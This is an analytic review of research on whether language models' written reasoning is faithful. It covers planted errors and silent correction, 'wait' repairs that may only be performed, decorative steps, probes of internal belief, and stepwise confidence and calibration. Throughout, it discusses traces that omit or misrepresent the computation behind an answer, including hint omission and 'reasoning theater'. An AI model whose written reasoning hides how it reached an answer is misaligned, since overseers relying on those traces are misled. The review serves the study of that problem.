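Jia and Mu argue that written reasoning is "decorative" on easy tasks, where the model gets the right answer whatever the text contains, and "load-bearing" on hard ones, where it follows the text even when that leads to a wrong answer. Their best evidence is Gemma's results across MMLU subjects, because the question format and the kinds of planted error stay the same. Error propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

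They also estimate that difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and error type for only 0.8%. This probably understates the role of error type. On multi-step arithmetic, altered numbers propagated in 64.5% of cases and verbal errors in only 18.6%. But the hardest category in the statistical analysis contained only altered numbers, so the estimate for difficulty may include some of that difference.

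For the reasoning model, the researchers altered the numbered steps in the answer shown to the user, which comes after the reasoning trace. If the finished trace was still in the context, the model could have copied the correct values from it, and its low rates of error propagation would show little about how it handles errors within a trace.

The division between bypass and self-correction depended on the judge's instructions. Jia and Mu repeated the judging with four versions of the instructions on the 15,336 Gemma continuations that ended correctly. The share labelled as bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, so they also ran a human study.

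Two annotators independently labelled 500 of Gemma's continuations without seeing the automatic labels. The instructions defined self-correction as a right answer with some sign in the text that the model had detected the error. The annotators agreed on 97.4% of cases and never disagreed about whether an error had propagated. Their agreed labels matched the published ones in 96.2% of cases on whether an error had propagated, but in only 76.0% on which of the three outcomes had occurred.

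In most of the mismatches, the published label was self-correction but the annotators chose silent bypass. They did so for 86 of the 119 cases with that published label. Jia and Mu identify one clause in the judge's instructions as the likely cause. Under that clause, a continuation counted as self-correction if it used the right values in later calculations, even if it never mentioned the error. With stricter instructions, the judge agreed with the annotators on 84.2% of the cases that could be compared, against 63.0% with the original instructions.

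The clause may not fully explain the mismatches, since it was written for mathematics and almost all of them were on MMLU and BBH. In many of the relabelled cases, the altered step named an option that didn't exist, or even the right option, and the model continued without comment. A step that names the right option may contain no error to correct. The sample deliberately included many disputed cases, so the 86 out of 119 is not a valid basis for rescaling the self-correction rates in the table. But Gemma's rates of 36.3% on MMLU and 21.7% on BBH are clearly too high under the study's own definition.

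In the human study, annotators also found less error propagation on BBH than the published labels showed. In 18 of the BBH cases they checked, the scoring program had misread a correct answer and marked it wrong, often by picking up a stray letter "A". In a small random sample, the annotators found error propagation in 6 of 25 BBH cases, where the published labels had 11. They found it in 4 of 27 MMLU cases and none of 8 GSM8K cases, so the tasks rank in the same order as under the published labels, but the differences between them are smaller.

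### Does a silent correction prove unfaithfulness?

The argument that a covert repair shows the written reasoning to be unfaithful starts from the error in the text. Anyone who followed the text from that error would get a wrong answer. The model got the right answer, so it must have used some computation that the text doesn't show, and the text is therefore unfaithful.

The conclusion is too broad, because every trace leaves out some computation. When a model writes "17 × 24 = 408", for example, it doesn't show how it multiplied the numbers. A silent correction shows only that the model didn't rely on one written value. It may still have relied on all the other steps, including the plan to multiply 17 by 24 and add 12.

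The model may also have taken the right value from the visible text. If a step miscopies 24 boxes from the problem as 23, the model can go back to the problem. The results of Yee and colleagues fit this explanation, since GPT-4 recovered from nearly all copying errors but from fewer calculation errors. A researcher could test it by preventing the model from drawing on the problem and the earlier steps after the error. If the recoveries stop, the right value came from that text. The position of the error also matters, because the model has more correct reasoning to continue from when the error comes late. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, silent bypass rose from 37.2% for early errors to 53.9% for late ones.

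Another possibility is that the model treats the error as a typo. A person who reads "17 × 24 = 398. Adding 12 gives 420" may well assume a misprint and carry on. This would explain why random typing errors made Claude 3 Opus recover silently from almost every wrong number. GPT-4o's "y = 2 × y" also looks like a miswritten version of the right relation. Such a slip makes the text inaccurate at one point without hiding how the model reached its answer.

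When the experimenter plants the error, the model never calculated 398, so the false step can't be a misleading report of its reasoning. Ignoring it may be the best way to keep the rest of the text accurate. Planted errors can show whether the model depends on a written step, but showing that it misreported a step of its own requires natural errors.

Finally, the model may recalculate openly without admitting a mistake. The text then contains a complete derivation of the answer, together with a wrong line that nothing depends on. The two studies classify this case in opposite ways:

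| Continuation after "17 × 24 = 398." | Yee and colleagues | Annotators in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Wait, that should be 408. The total is 420." | faithful | self-correction |
| "17 × 24 = 408, and 408 + 12 = 420." | faithful | silent bypass |
| "Adding 12 gives 420." | unfaithful | silent bypass |

Only the third continuation supports the argument, and then only if the problem is new to the model and the product 408 appears nowhere else in the text. In that case the model must have found the right value without writing it, so the text is incomplete at that step.

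A right answer after a trace that reaches a wrong conclusion is stronger evidence, because the answer departs from the outcome of the whole trace. Phan and colleagues found this was common in models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. Coders would still have to check whether the text after the trace solves the problem again, because the answer would then have a visible derivation outside the trace.

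### What silent-correction rates add to other tests

The most common test of faithfulness puts a hint in the prompt and checks whether the model's written reasoning mentions using it. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Arcuschin and colleagues instead ask a model whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. If the model systematically gives the same answer to both, with a plausible argument each time, those arguments are unlikely to be its real reasons. By the paper's criteria, this happened in 13.49% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget.

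Both tests can reveal that a model left out the reason for its answer, but they don't show which written steps the answer depends on. Silent corrections can show this, because each one is a case where the model wrote a particular value and didn't use it. Researchers also don't need to edit the text when the errors are natural. Barez and colleagues point out that a model may behave unpredictably after an edit simply because it would never have written such text itself.

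Silent-correction rates can't replace the other tests. A model with no silent corrections might follow every written step and still omit the hint that led it to choose those steps. Error propagation has the same limitation, since it shows that the text influenced the answer but not that the text includes every other influence. Both measures also need steps whose correct values are known, so they work better for arithmetic than for questions of judgement.

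A useful report would give the share of natural errors that the model corrected silently and sort them by where the right value probably came from: the problem or an earlier step, a written recalculation, or no visible source. If a model silently corrects 40 of 200 errors, and the right value was available in the text for 30 of them, only the other 10 suggest that the model did relevant work it didn't write down. Those 10 still need to be checked for memorised answers, for example by changing the numbers in the problem and seeing whether the model still recovers.

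## Testing whether a repair is only performed

A model can write "Wait, let me check that", work through a sum again, and give the answer it would have given anyway. Readers may take this as a sign of careful work, so researchers need ways to test whether the check affected the answer.

### Performed repairs and real checks

A performed repair is text that looks like a repair but has no effect on the model's answer or on its internal commitment to that answer. This definition does not depend on intent. A model may write "wait" only because the word was common in its training traces, and none of the tests below could detect a wish to impress the reader.

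Taken literally, the definition also covers some real checks. If someone adds up a bill twice and gets the same total, the second sum changes nothing, but it is still a real check because a different total would have led to a different payment. The definition must therefore also require that the passage would have had no effect even if the text before it had contained an error.

| | No error before the check | Error before the check |
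| --- | --- | --- |
| Real check | the answer stays the same | the answer changes, at least some of the time |
| Performed check | the answer stays the same | the answer stays the same |

The two rows differ only in the last column, so we can't tell which kind of check a trace contains if there was no error before the check. Until someone has tested the check on an error, "confirmatory" is a safer label than "performed" for a passage that leaves the answer unchanged.

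### Four tests

| Test | What the researcher does | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated value | compares the answer in the text before and after the passage | a real check that finds nothing wrong looks the same as a performed one |
| Answer probability | stops the trace before and after the passage and measures how likely each answer is | a probability that is already near 100% has no room to rise |
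| Removal or alteration | deletes or edits the passage and lets the model answer | the rest of the trace may contain the same information |
| Internal signal | reads the favoured answer from the model's activity around the passage | a shift at that point may have another cause |

The tests are ordered from least to most sensitive. The stated value can stay the same while the probability changes, and internal activity can change before either. Even a sensitive test can't show that the passage caused a change unless it removes or alters the passage.

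### Does the stated value change?

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared successive answers in traces from eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. The researchers collected 3,427 traces per model on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model marked each line that offered an answer, and the researchers treated the text between one answer and the next as a reflection. People reviewed 426 of the marked answers and judged that 94% had been marked correctly.

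Over 90% of the reflections ended with the same answer as before or another correct version of it. In most cases, under 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

These figures don't show that the reflections were only performed, because most first answers were probably right, at least in the stronger models. Qwen3-8B, for example, finished with an average accuracy of 84.7%, and reflections added at most 3.5 points, so its first answers were right over 80% of the time. Even a perfect checker would mostly confirm answers like these. The method also starts at the first complete answer, so it misses earlier repairs, such as when a model corrects 398 to 408 before reaching its first total.

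### Does the probability of the answer move?

A model can become more confident in an answer without changing it. To measure this, researchers stop a trace at many points, ask for the answer at each one, and record the probability the model gives to the right answer. Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, found that this probability often rises suddenly. They located the jump by finding the point where the average of the four measurements after it most exceeded the average of the four before it.

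They then divided the occurrences of "wait" into those before the jump and those after it. They call a "wait" before the jump "rethink", because it typically extends or redirects the reasoning, as in "Wait, but in this case …". They call one after the jump "recall", because it typically goes back over a result the model has already reached, as in "Wait, but let me double-check …". Performed repairs are more likely among the later ones, when the answer is already nearly settled.

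The position of a "wait" isn't enough to identify a repair that is only performed. Every trace has a point where the probability rises most, even if the growth is gradual, so every "wait" comes before or after that point. A "wait" before the largest rise may not have caused it, and one after it may still introduce a real check. Hwang and colleagues present their results as correlations and say that causal claims would need experiments on individual occurrences of "wait".

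Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, estimated the probability of the right answer without stopping the trace. At the end of each step, they used a technique called the logit lens to convert the model's internal activity directly into this probability. They counted the model as committed when the probability exceeded 30%, and compared that with whether the text had stated the answer yet. The two agreed on 61.9% of steps across nine models and seven sets of problems.

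The most common kind of mismatch was a step where the probability barely changed, which Li and colleagues call a confabulated step. They examined 1,704 such steps in 314 traces. The committed answer did not change during any of them, and in 90.1% the probability changed by less than 0.1 percentage points.

That result is weaker than it sounds, because the sample included only steps with an almost flat probability, which would leave out a check that overturned the answer. The steps also include every kind of text, so the figures don't give a rate for repairs. And the logit lens can miss knowledge the model has. In one trace, Qwen2.5-14B derived a minimum of 16 in one step, but the measured probability stayed at zero until the next step stated the answer.

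### Does removing or altering the passage change the answer?

The simplest way to remove checks is to end the trace early. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, it used 29.9% fewer tokens and its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. On the 2025 AIME problems, accuracy fell from 70.8% to 65.0%. The text after the first answer therefore improved accuracy, though missing corrections don't explain all of the loss. The average loss of 3.8 points exceeds the largest gain Kang and colleagues attributed to reflections in any of the eight models, so the program that decided when to stop probably also cut off some traces before the model had a real answer.

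Li and colleagues cut each of 2,088 traces at the flat step where the right answer had the highest probability, then asked for the answer. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher than after a cut at a random step in the same trace, and 2.8 points higher than after a cut one or two steps away, but choosing the flat step this way gave it an advantage from the start. On MATH-500 and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, cutting at the flat step did no better than cutting at a nearby step.

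In their other experiment, they overwrote one step with text of the same length from a different problem and left the rest of the trace in place. Overwriting a flat step changed accuracy by only 0.2 points, within the range of chance, while overwriting a nearby or random step lowered it by about 2 points. This is better evidence that the flat steps contribute little. However, the rest of the trace could still supply the answer, which may explain why overwriting even a random step had so little effect.

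### The true-thinking score

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, score each step by how much it affects the answer. They alter a step by making small random changes to its numbers, then ask for the answer straight away. They do this twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered as well:

true-thinking score = ½ × (|A| + |B|)

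A and B are each the probability of the answer with the step intact minus its probability with the step altered. The earlier steps are intact for A and altered for B. The answer is the one the model gives after its full trace, whether or not it is right. The score uses the absolute values of A and B, so a step that misleads the model counts as much as one that helps.

Suppose a trace multiplies 17 by 24, adds 12, and then repeats the multiplication as a check. With the earlier steps intact, the model gives the correct answer, 420, a probability of 97% with the check as written and 96% with the check altered, so A is 0.01. With the earlier numbers altered, the probability is 55% with the correct check and 15% with the altered one, so B is 0.40. The score is (0.01 + 0.40)/2, about 0.2. B shows that the model relies on the check when the earlier steps are wrong, so researchers who measured only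 A would have wrongly dismissed the check as useless.

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it has minimal effect, defined as a score of 0.005 or less. On the MATH problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Most of these decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-verification, in which the model appears to check its own work. Checks can therefore be decorative, but these figures don't show what share of them are.

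A step with a low score may still be useful. If a trace checks the same product twice, each check may score low because the other is still there. The researchers addressed this by removing many low-scoring steps together. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when they removed up to half of its steps, starting with the lowest scores, but lost accuracy quickly when they started with the highest. The method also works by changing numbers, so it is better suited to checks that recalculate something than to checks made only in words.

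### Do internal signals shift at that point?

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity partway through a trace. They studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-120b on multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, the probes could often identify the final answer near the start of the trace, long before another language model could predict it from the text. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, the probes and the text-reading model improved at more similar rates over the trace, especially for DeepSeek-R1.

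They then looked at turning points, the steps where the trace backtracks, reconsiders something or announces a realisation. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. These traces had 2.0 turning points per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the others. Turning points are thus more common when the model is less settled, but the difference is much smaller than suggested by the abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in belief.

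In one of the settled traces, about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe predicted the final answer with over 90% confidence from the start, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe predicted an answer that was right for Python 2 until the trace discussed how Python 3 differs. The written answer and the probe's prediction changed at about the same point.

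Boppana and colleagues found no reliable pattern across traces of turning points following shifts in the model's answer probabilities. They defined a shift as a change of 20 points in the leading answer's probability from one step to the next, and looked for turning points within ten steps. For DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift as in stretches without one on MMLU, but not on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, turning points tended to come before shifts instead. The results also changed substantially with the window size and the shift threshold.

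The choice of signal may explain some of this. A model can doubt its method without favouring a different answer, and a probe for the answer would not detect that doubt. Jiang and colleagues' measure of whether an approach is likely to succeed did drop just before such markers. An answer probe whose output stays flat is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that a repair was only performed.

### Do repairs go with failure because problems are hard?

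Some researchers judge repairs by whether the traces containing them end in correct answers. The largest study of this kind, *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), used reinforcement learning to train small models on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle about freeing a car from a crowded grid. GPT-4o found a shift, meaning a visible change of strategy, in only 6.31% of the more than one million traces collected at regular points during training.

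| Model | Task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| | mathematics | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| | Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |

Across all three tasks combined, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy was 2.57% with a shift and 16.44% without. This comparison is misleading because about 83% of the model's shifts came from Rush Hour, where it solved almost nothing whether it shifted or not.

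The mathematics results are more informative, but difficulty affects them too. Hard problems give a model more reason to change course and make it more likely to fail, so shifts and failures would occur together even if shifts did no harm. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared attempts at the same problem, the gap for Qwen2.5-1.5B shrank from 18.4 points to 8.3, so more than half of the original gap came from which problems prompted shifts. The remaining gap could have a similar cause, since a model has more reason to change course when an attempt is already going wrong.

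The crossword results are unclear. Shifted traces did 10.5 points better in one analysis and 6.2 points worse in another, although both analyses list the same number of traces.

Hwang and colleagues found that words linked to wrong answers can still be useful. At the start of a paragraph, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces gave "wait" an average probability of 25.8% in traces that ended in a wrong answer and 15.4% in those that ended in a right one. Yet blocking the five words most strongly linked to wrong answers, including "wait", lowered the model's accuracy from 81.0% to 77.3%. The five also included "but", "in" and "if", so the loss can't all be attributed to missing repairs.

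D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also ran each problem a second time with an added cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." On MATH-500, accuracy rose by 8.41 points, from 32.2% to 40.6%, as 50,574 wrong answers became right and 23,500 right answers became wrong. The gain was only 0.45 points on crosswords and 0.01 on Rush Hour.

The 8.41-point gain is an average over all the mathematics samples, although the abstract links these gains to high uncertainty. The gains were larger among the fifth of samples where the model was most uncertain, but spontaneous shifts still did not reliably help there. In mathematics, accuracy in that group was 7.4 points lower with a shift than without one, though this difference could be due to chance when attempts at the same problem are compared. A second run with a neutral cue would help show how much of the 8.41-point gain came from the expression of doubt.

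The study's prompts invited the models to reconsider, so the shifts it calls spontaneous were not strictly unprompted. The trained models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the 6.31% figure is a poor guide to large reasoning models. The researchers also tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, but the paper reports conflicting rates. For DeepSeek-R1, it gives a maximum of 0.25% in one place and an overall rate of 4.96% in another.

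Low accuracy after a shift is not evidence that the shift was only performed. A performed repair by definition leaves the answer unchanged, and a model that abandons a good method for a bad one has changed its answer. The study gives reason to doubt that shifts usually help these small models, but it doesn't show that they have no effect.

### Placing a known error before the check

Comparing attempts at the same problem controls for difficulty, but an unchanged answer still doesn't show that a check was only performed, because a working check should leave a right answer unchanged. The researcher therefore has to insert an error before the check, so that a working check has something to change.

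Zhao and colleagues altered numbers in the steps before a self-verification passage, left the passage itself correct, and asked the model for the answer. Sometimes the model followed the passage and answered correctly, and sometimes it ignored the passage and answered incorrectly. It can't have ignored the passage because there was nothing to correct, since the earlier steps were wrong and the passage contained what the model needed.

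The researchers then steered the model's internal activity during the ignored passages, in a direction they had found by comparing high-scoring and low-scoring steps. At the best layer, this corrected about 51% of the wrong answers, though a layer chosen in advance might correct fewer. So at least some of the time, the model could have used the check but did not.

This control tests whether a model uses a check that is already on the page. The model wrote the check before the researchers introduced the error, so the control can't show whether it would have found the error itself. A fuller experiment would have the model write the check again:

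1. Find traces in which the model, unprompted, checks a right result and confirms it.
2. Copy each trace up to the opening words of the check, such as "Wait, let me check". In the copy, put an error in the result and update any later figures that depend on it.
3. Let the model continue from both versions many times.
4. Delete the opening words from the faulty version and let the model continue from that as well.

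Suppose there are 200 continuations of each kind. From the faulty version, the model reaches the right answer 120 times with the check's opening words and 50 times without them, so starting the check raises recovery from 25% to 60%. If the counts were 52 and 50, starting the check would have almost no effect. The error-free version shows how often the check overturns right answers, which does harm even if the check also catches errors.

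The result describes a type of check in a particular model. It can't prove that any single passage was performed, since a check that works 60% of the time still fails 40% of the time. It also doesn't measure how often the model starts checking, because the experimenter keeps the opening words in place. The experiment should include traces cut after natural errors, since models can miss those even when they catch planted ones.

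### Corrections as a figure of style

Outside reasoning traces, the form of a repair can be stylistic. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, discusses chatbot sentences such as "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." These sentences use a figure that classical writers called epanorthosis, in which a speaker returns to something just said to strengthen, soften or withdraw it. The Roman teacher Quintilian observed that a speaker who pretends to reconsider a remark seems less calculating to a judge.

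Coders can separate many of these cases from repairs by checking whether the text ever asserted the rejected version. The sentence about the journey has no reparandum, because nobody had said that the journey was a course. "The total is not 410. It is 420" is a repair if the reply gave 410 earlier. Otherwise it is only a contrast. "Good, or rather excellent" is harder to classify, because the writer does assert "good" before replacing it. It has the form of an appropriateness repair, and coders often can't test its effect because an ordinary reply may have no final answer to check.

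Boggia counted "not X, but Y" and similar patterns in texts by three Claude models and by people. In speeches, the models used them 33.5 times per 10,000 words and people 14.9 times. In informal answers to questions, the rates were 1.3 for the models and 8.2 for people. Boggia calls the results suggestive because neither difference would remain statistically significant after correcting for the essay's seven comparisons. The human speeches were also much older than the models' texts.

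Errors in the automatic count could further change the comparison between humans and models. In a check of a similar detector for Italian, 82% of the matches in model text were real examples of the figure, but only 17% of those in human text were. If the English detector has the same error rates, the human rate in informal answers would fall from 8.2 to about 1.4, close to the models' rate, while the difference in speeches would grow.

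A one-line instruction to avoid such contrasts reduced them by about 70% in Italian speeches and argumentative essays. So the models can write these genres with far fewer of them, although Boggia did not measure whether the content stayed the same.

### Stock phrases from training

Training can supply stock phrases for corrections in reasoning too. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* uses 8,416 constructed examples of partial reasoning that ends in a wrong step. The preferred continuation combines a stock correction phrase with the right step, and the rejected one carries on from the error. Because every example contains an error before the phrase, this stage of training never shows the model a correct step that it should leave alone.

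The researchers then identified self-correction by searching the trained models' answers for the same phrases, so a model that had learned only the wording would count as correcting itself. Accuracy is a better guide, but it provides only modest evidence of self-correction. Across seven models, accuracy on MATH ranged from 0.8 points lower to 1.5 points higher than with an established method that trained models to prefer correct steps without adding correction phrases.

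Kang and colleagues tested more directly whether examples of correction teach a model to correct. They trained two small models on sets of traces, varying the share of traces that contained a successful correction from 0% to 100%. The chance that a model would follow a wrong answer with a right one showed no upward trend as that share increased. It stayed between 5.0% and 5.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and between 3.6% and 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B.

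Hwang and colleagues compared two models built on Qwen2.5-32B, one trained on about 800,000 examples and the other, s1.1-32B, on about 1,000 reasoning traces. Before the jump in answer probability, s1.1-32B wrote "wait" about 1.5 times as often as the other model. But in the model with more training, an early "wait" was about four times as likely to precede a rise of more than 80 points. Blocking the words linked to wrong answers lowered that model's accuracy but slightly raised the accuracy of s1.1-32B, from 70.2% to 71.2%. The smaller training set seems to have taught s1.1-32B to write "wait" more successfully than it taught the reasoning that should follow.

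## Comparing repair with calibration

Readers often take "wait" as a sign that a model is unsure. Researchers more often ask the model for its confidence as a percentage, or compute a probability, and compare that figure with how often the model is right. In the models tested so far, these measures often disagree with repairs, even though noticing an error and doubting an answer seem to need the same information.

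### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. It discriminates well if it gives higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. AUROC measures discrimination, as it did for the error probes. Here it is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has higher confidence, with ties counting as half.

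Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right:

| Model | Confidence in the 70 right answers | Confidence in the 30 wrong answers | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70% | 70% | 0 points | 0.5 |
| B | 99% | 98% | 30.1 points | 1.0 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every answer the same confidence, so its confidence can't help users decide which answers to check. Model B ranks its answers perfectly, but it gives its wrong answers 98% confidence, so a user who took that figure at face value would accept them all. Model B's problem is easier to fix because a user who knows its record can treat 98% as a warning, while relabelling Model A's single confidence value still wouldn't rank its answers.

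Training can improve calibration without improving discrimination. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for well-calibrated confidence. Its calibration error fell but its AUROC did not rise, because its confidence scores were still limited to a few high values. The model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

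Stated confidence seems to track accuracy more closely in larger reasoning models. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and the actual chance of being right for five such models, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, compared with 0.48 for other models. The five models could still be overconfident, because the correlation can be high even when every confidence value is too high.

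All these figures describe whole answers, whereas a repair happens at a particular point in an answer. A model could be right on 70% of the answers it rates at 70% without ever finding a faulty step, and one that openly fixes many of its errors could still report 95% confidence in every answer. A repair also changes what the model is rating, so high confidence in the final answer may be justified once the error is gone. To compare repair with calibration, researchers need to know the model's confidence at the point where the error occurs.

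### Confidence stated at each step

Theron measured this in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*. Four instruction-tuned models worked through school and competition mathematics problems in numbered steps. After each step, they separately stated their confidence in that step and in all their work so far. From 15,200 traces, Theron kept the correctly formatted ones on problems that the model solved only some of the time, including 2,017 traces with an error.

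| Model | Confidence in everything so far, at the first error | Errors with a drop of 10 points or more | Matched correct steps with such a drop | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.1% | 1.6% | 1.4% | 0.537 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2% | 8.7% | 4.1% | 0.561 |
| Mistral-7B | 99.2% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.525 |
| Phi-4 (14.7B) | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.500 |

The AUROC compares steps before the first error only with steps from the error onwards that have the same step number. Without that restriction, the step number alone would give an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.74, because later steps are more likely to come after an error. Llama shows a faint signal. Its confidence dropped about twice as often at errors as at correct steps, but more than nine in ten of its errors came without a clear drop.

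The models' overall confidence also failed to reflect how uncertainty accumulates across steps. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right given that the earlier steps are right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. At the first error, Qwen's confidence in all the steps so far was on average 9.2 points higher than its ratings of the individual steps implied.

Claude Opus 5.5 located the errors using a reference solution, without seeing the stated confidence. In tests, it found the exact step in 85 of 100 faulty solutions, came within one step in 94, and found no error in 97 of 100 correct solutions. Theron checked 30 of the study's own traces blind and agreed with Claude on the exact step in 28, but all 30 had wrong answers and came from only two of the models.

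Llama's average confidence was 97.9% one step before the marked error, 97.2% at it and 97.2% one step after, and the other models' averages were just as flat. The judge marking errors one step too early or too late therefore can't explain why no brief dip in confidence appeared.

The result is weaker evidence about what the models represent internally. Phi-4 answered 100% almost every time, which forces the AUROC to about 0.5 regardless of its internal activity. Probes of another small model's internal activity have detected arithmetic errors with over 90% accuracy. Theron accepts that the models might represent an error internally without expressing it as a percentage, and does not compare the percentages with token probabilities.

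### What planted doubt does

Theron then cut traces just after a faulty step and replaced the model's own ratings with either 95% or 10%. In another version, the ratings stayed and a sentence beginning "Wait" announced that the step contained an error. Theron also planted the two ratings after correct steps. These are the percentages of continuations that reached the right answer:

| Model | Error, 95% planted | Error, 10% planted | Error, "Wait" sentence | Correct step, 95% planted | Correct step, 10% planted |
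| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 27.5 | 37.0 | 92.6 | 89.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 20.8 | 35.2 | 81.8 | 68.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7 | 8.4 | 13.3 | 69.7 | 62.1 |
| Phi-4 | 2.0 | 24.5 | 43.0 | 93.8 | 75.7 |

Planting a low confidence rating raised the correction rate by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points compared with planting a high one. Part of that gap comes from the high rating reducing correction. Llama recovered from 13.4% of errors when its own ratings were left in place. A planted low rating raised that rate by 7.4 points, and a high one lowered it by 2.8. Phi-4's large gain is based on only 25 faulty openings.

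Doubt also did harm when it followed correct steps, lowering the share of right answers by 3.5 to 18.1 percentage points. The largest loss, 22.8 points, came in Llama when the prompt also told the model to re-examine its work if its rating fell below 50%.

These gains and losses determine how accurate an external checker must be before its warnings help. In Llama, a low rating planted after an error gains 10.2 points, and one planted after a correct step loses 13.0. The checker therefore has to be right in more than 13.0/(10.2 + 13.0), or 56%, of the cases it flags. The threshold is 36% for Qwen, 45% for Phi-4 and 67% for Mistral.

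### Monitoring and control

Theron concludes that monitoring fails in these models while control works. The distinction comes from a framework by the psychologists Nelson and Narens, which *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) adapts for language models. Monitoring is keeping track of how well a task is going, and control is changing what one does as a result. A person may doubt an answer and give it anyway, or double-check everything without knowing which parts are weak.

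The evidence for control is weaker than this conclusion suggests. When instructed to re-examine low-rated work and given a planted low rating, Llama wrote words of reconsideration in 92.3% of continuations after errors and 91.7% after correct steps. For Phi-4, the figure was 83.5% in both cases. The models reacted to the rating almost regardless of whether it was deserved. Reconsidering a wrong step sometimes fixes it, which is enough to produce the gains.

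*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* reports a similar effect in two Qwen3 base models. Short expressions of doubt that gave no hint about what was wrong, such as "Wait, is that correct?", led to a right answer in around 15% of failed traces. The test used only failed traces, so it couldn't show how often the same words would have led a correct trace to a wrong answer.

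Other models show the opposite failure. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) reports that accuracy generally rose with self-reported confidence, but low confidence did not consistently lead to longer reasoning. Several open models wrote more when they were confident. This is consistent with Theron's result, because a model may recognise a hard question without recognising the step at which it goes wrong.

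### Tests on reasoning models

Theron cautions that the findings may not extend to reasoning models or to models with at least 70 billion parameters. Training on long reasoning traces teaches models to re-examine their steps, and the models Theron tested had little such training. The required format also left them little room to re-examine a step, since each step had to end in two numbers.

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on reasoning models in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. They marked every sentence that proposed an answer in the reasoning traces of three 32-billion-parameter models. About 87% of traces contained only one distinct answer, but the models proposed it about eight times on average before stopping. They then copied the trace up to each proposal, added the words "My confidence in this answer,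 on a scale from 0 to 9, is", and read the probability the model gave each digit.

Stated confidence was weakly related to whether the model then settled on the answer it had proposed. The rank correlation was 0.15 across all proposals and 0.22 within a trace, where the highest possible value was a little under 0.6. The entropy of the proposal sentence, a measure of how uncertain the model was about its words, was not significantly related to this outcome.

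Internal activity was more informative. Cheng and colleagues found a pattern of activity that separated high stated confidence from low. Adding it to the model's activity at a proposal lowered the probability that the next token would be a word such as "Wait" or "But" by 22 to 34 percentage points, and subtracting it raised that probability by 36 to 42 points. When they left the activity unchanged, the pattern's strength correlated with settling on an answer in two models (0.49 and 0.64) but not in the third, which was trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces.

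So confidence can influence whether a reasoning model backtracks, though steering doesn't prove that it normally does. When the researchers suppressed doubt by adding a weak version of the pattern from the start of each trace, OLMo-3's traces became about 15% shorter on average, but its accuracy on the 2026 AIME problems fell from 80.8% to 75.8%.

Stated confidence may mainly reflect whether a model will commit to its answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) had models answer a question, rate their confidence, and later choose whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". The ratings predicted that choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right. This also held for four reasoning models. High confidence after a repair could therefore mean only that the model is ready to stop revising its answer.

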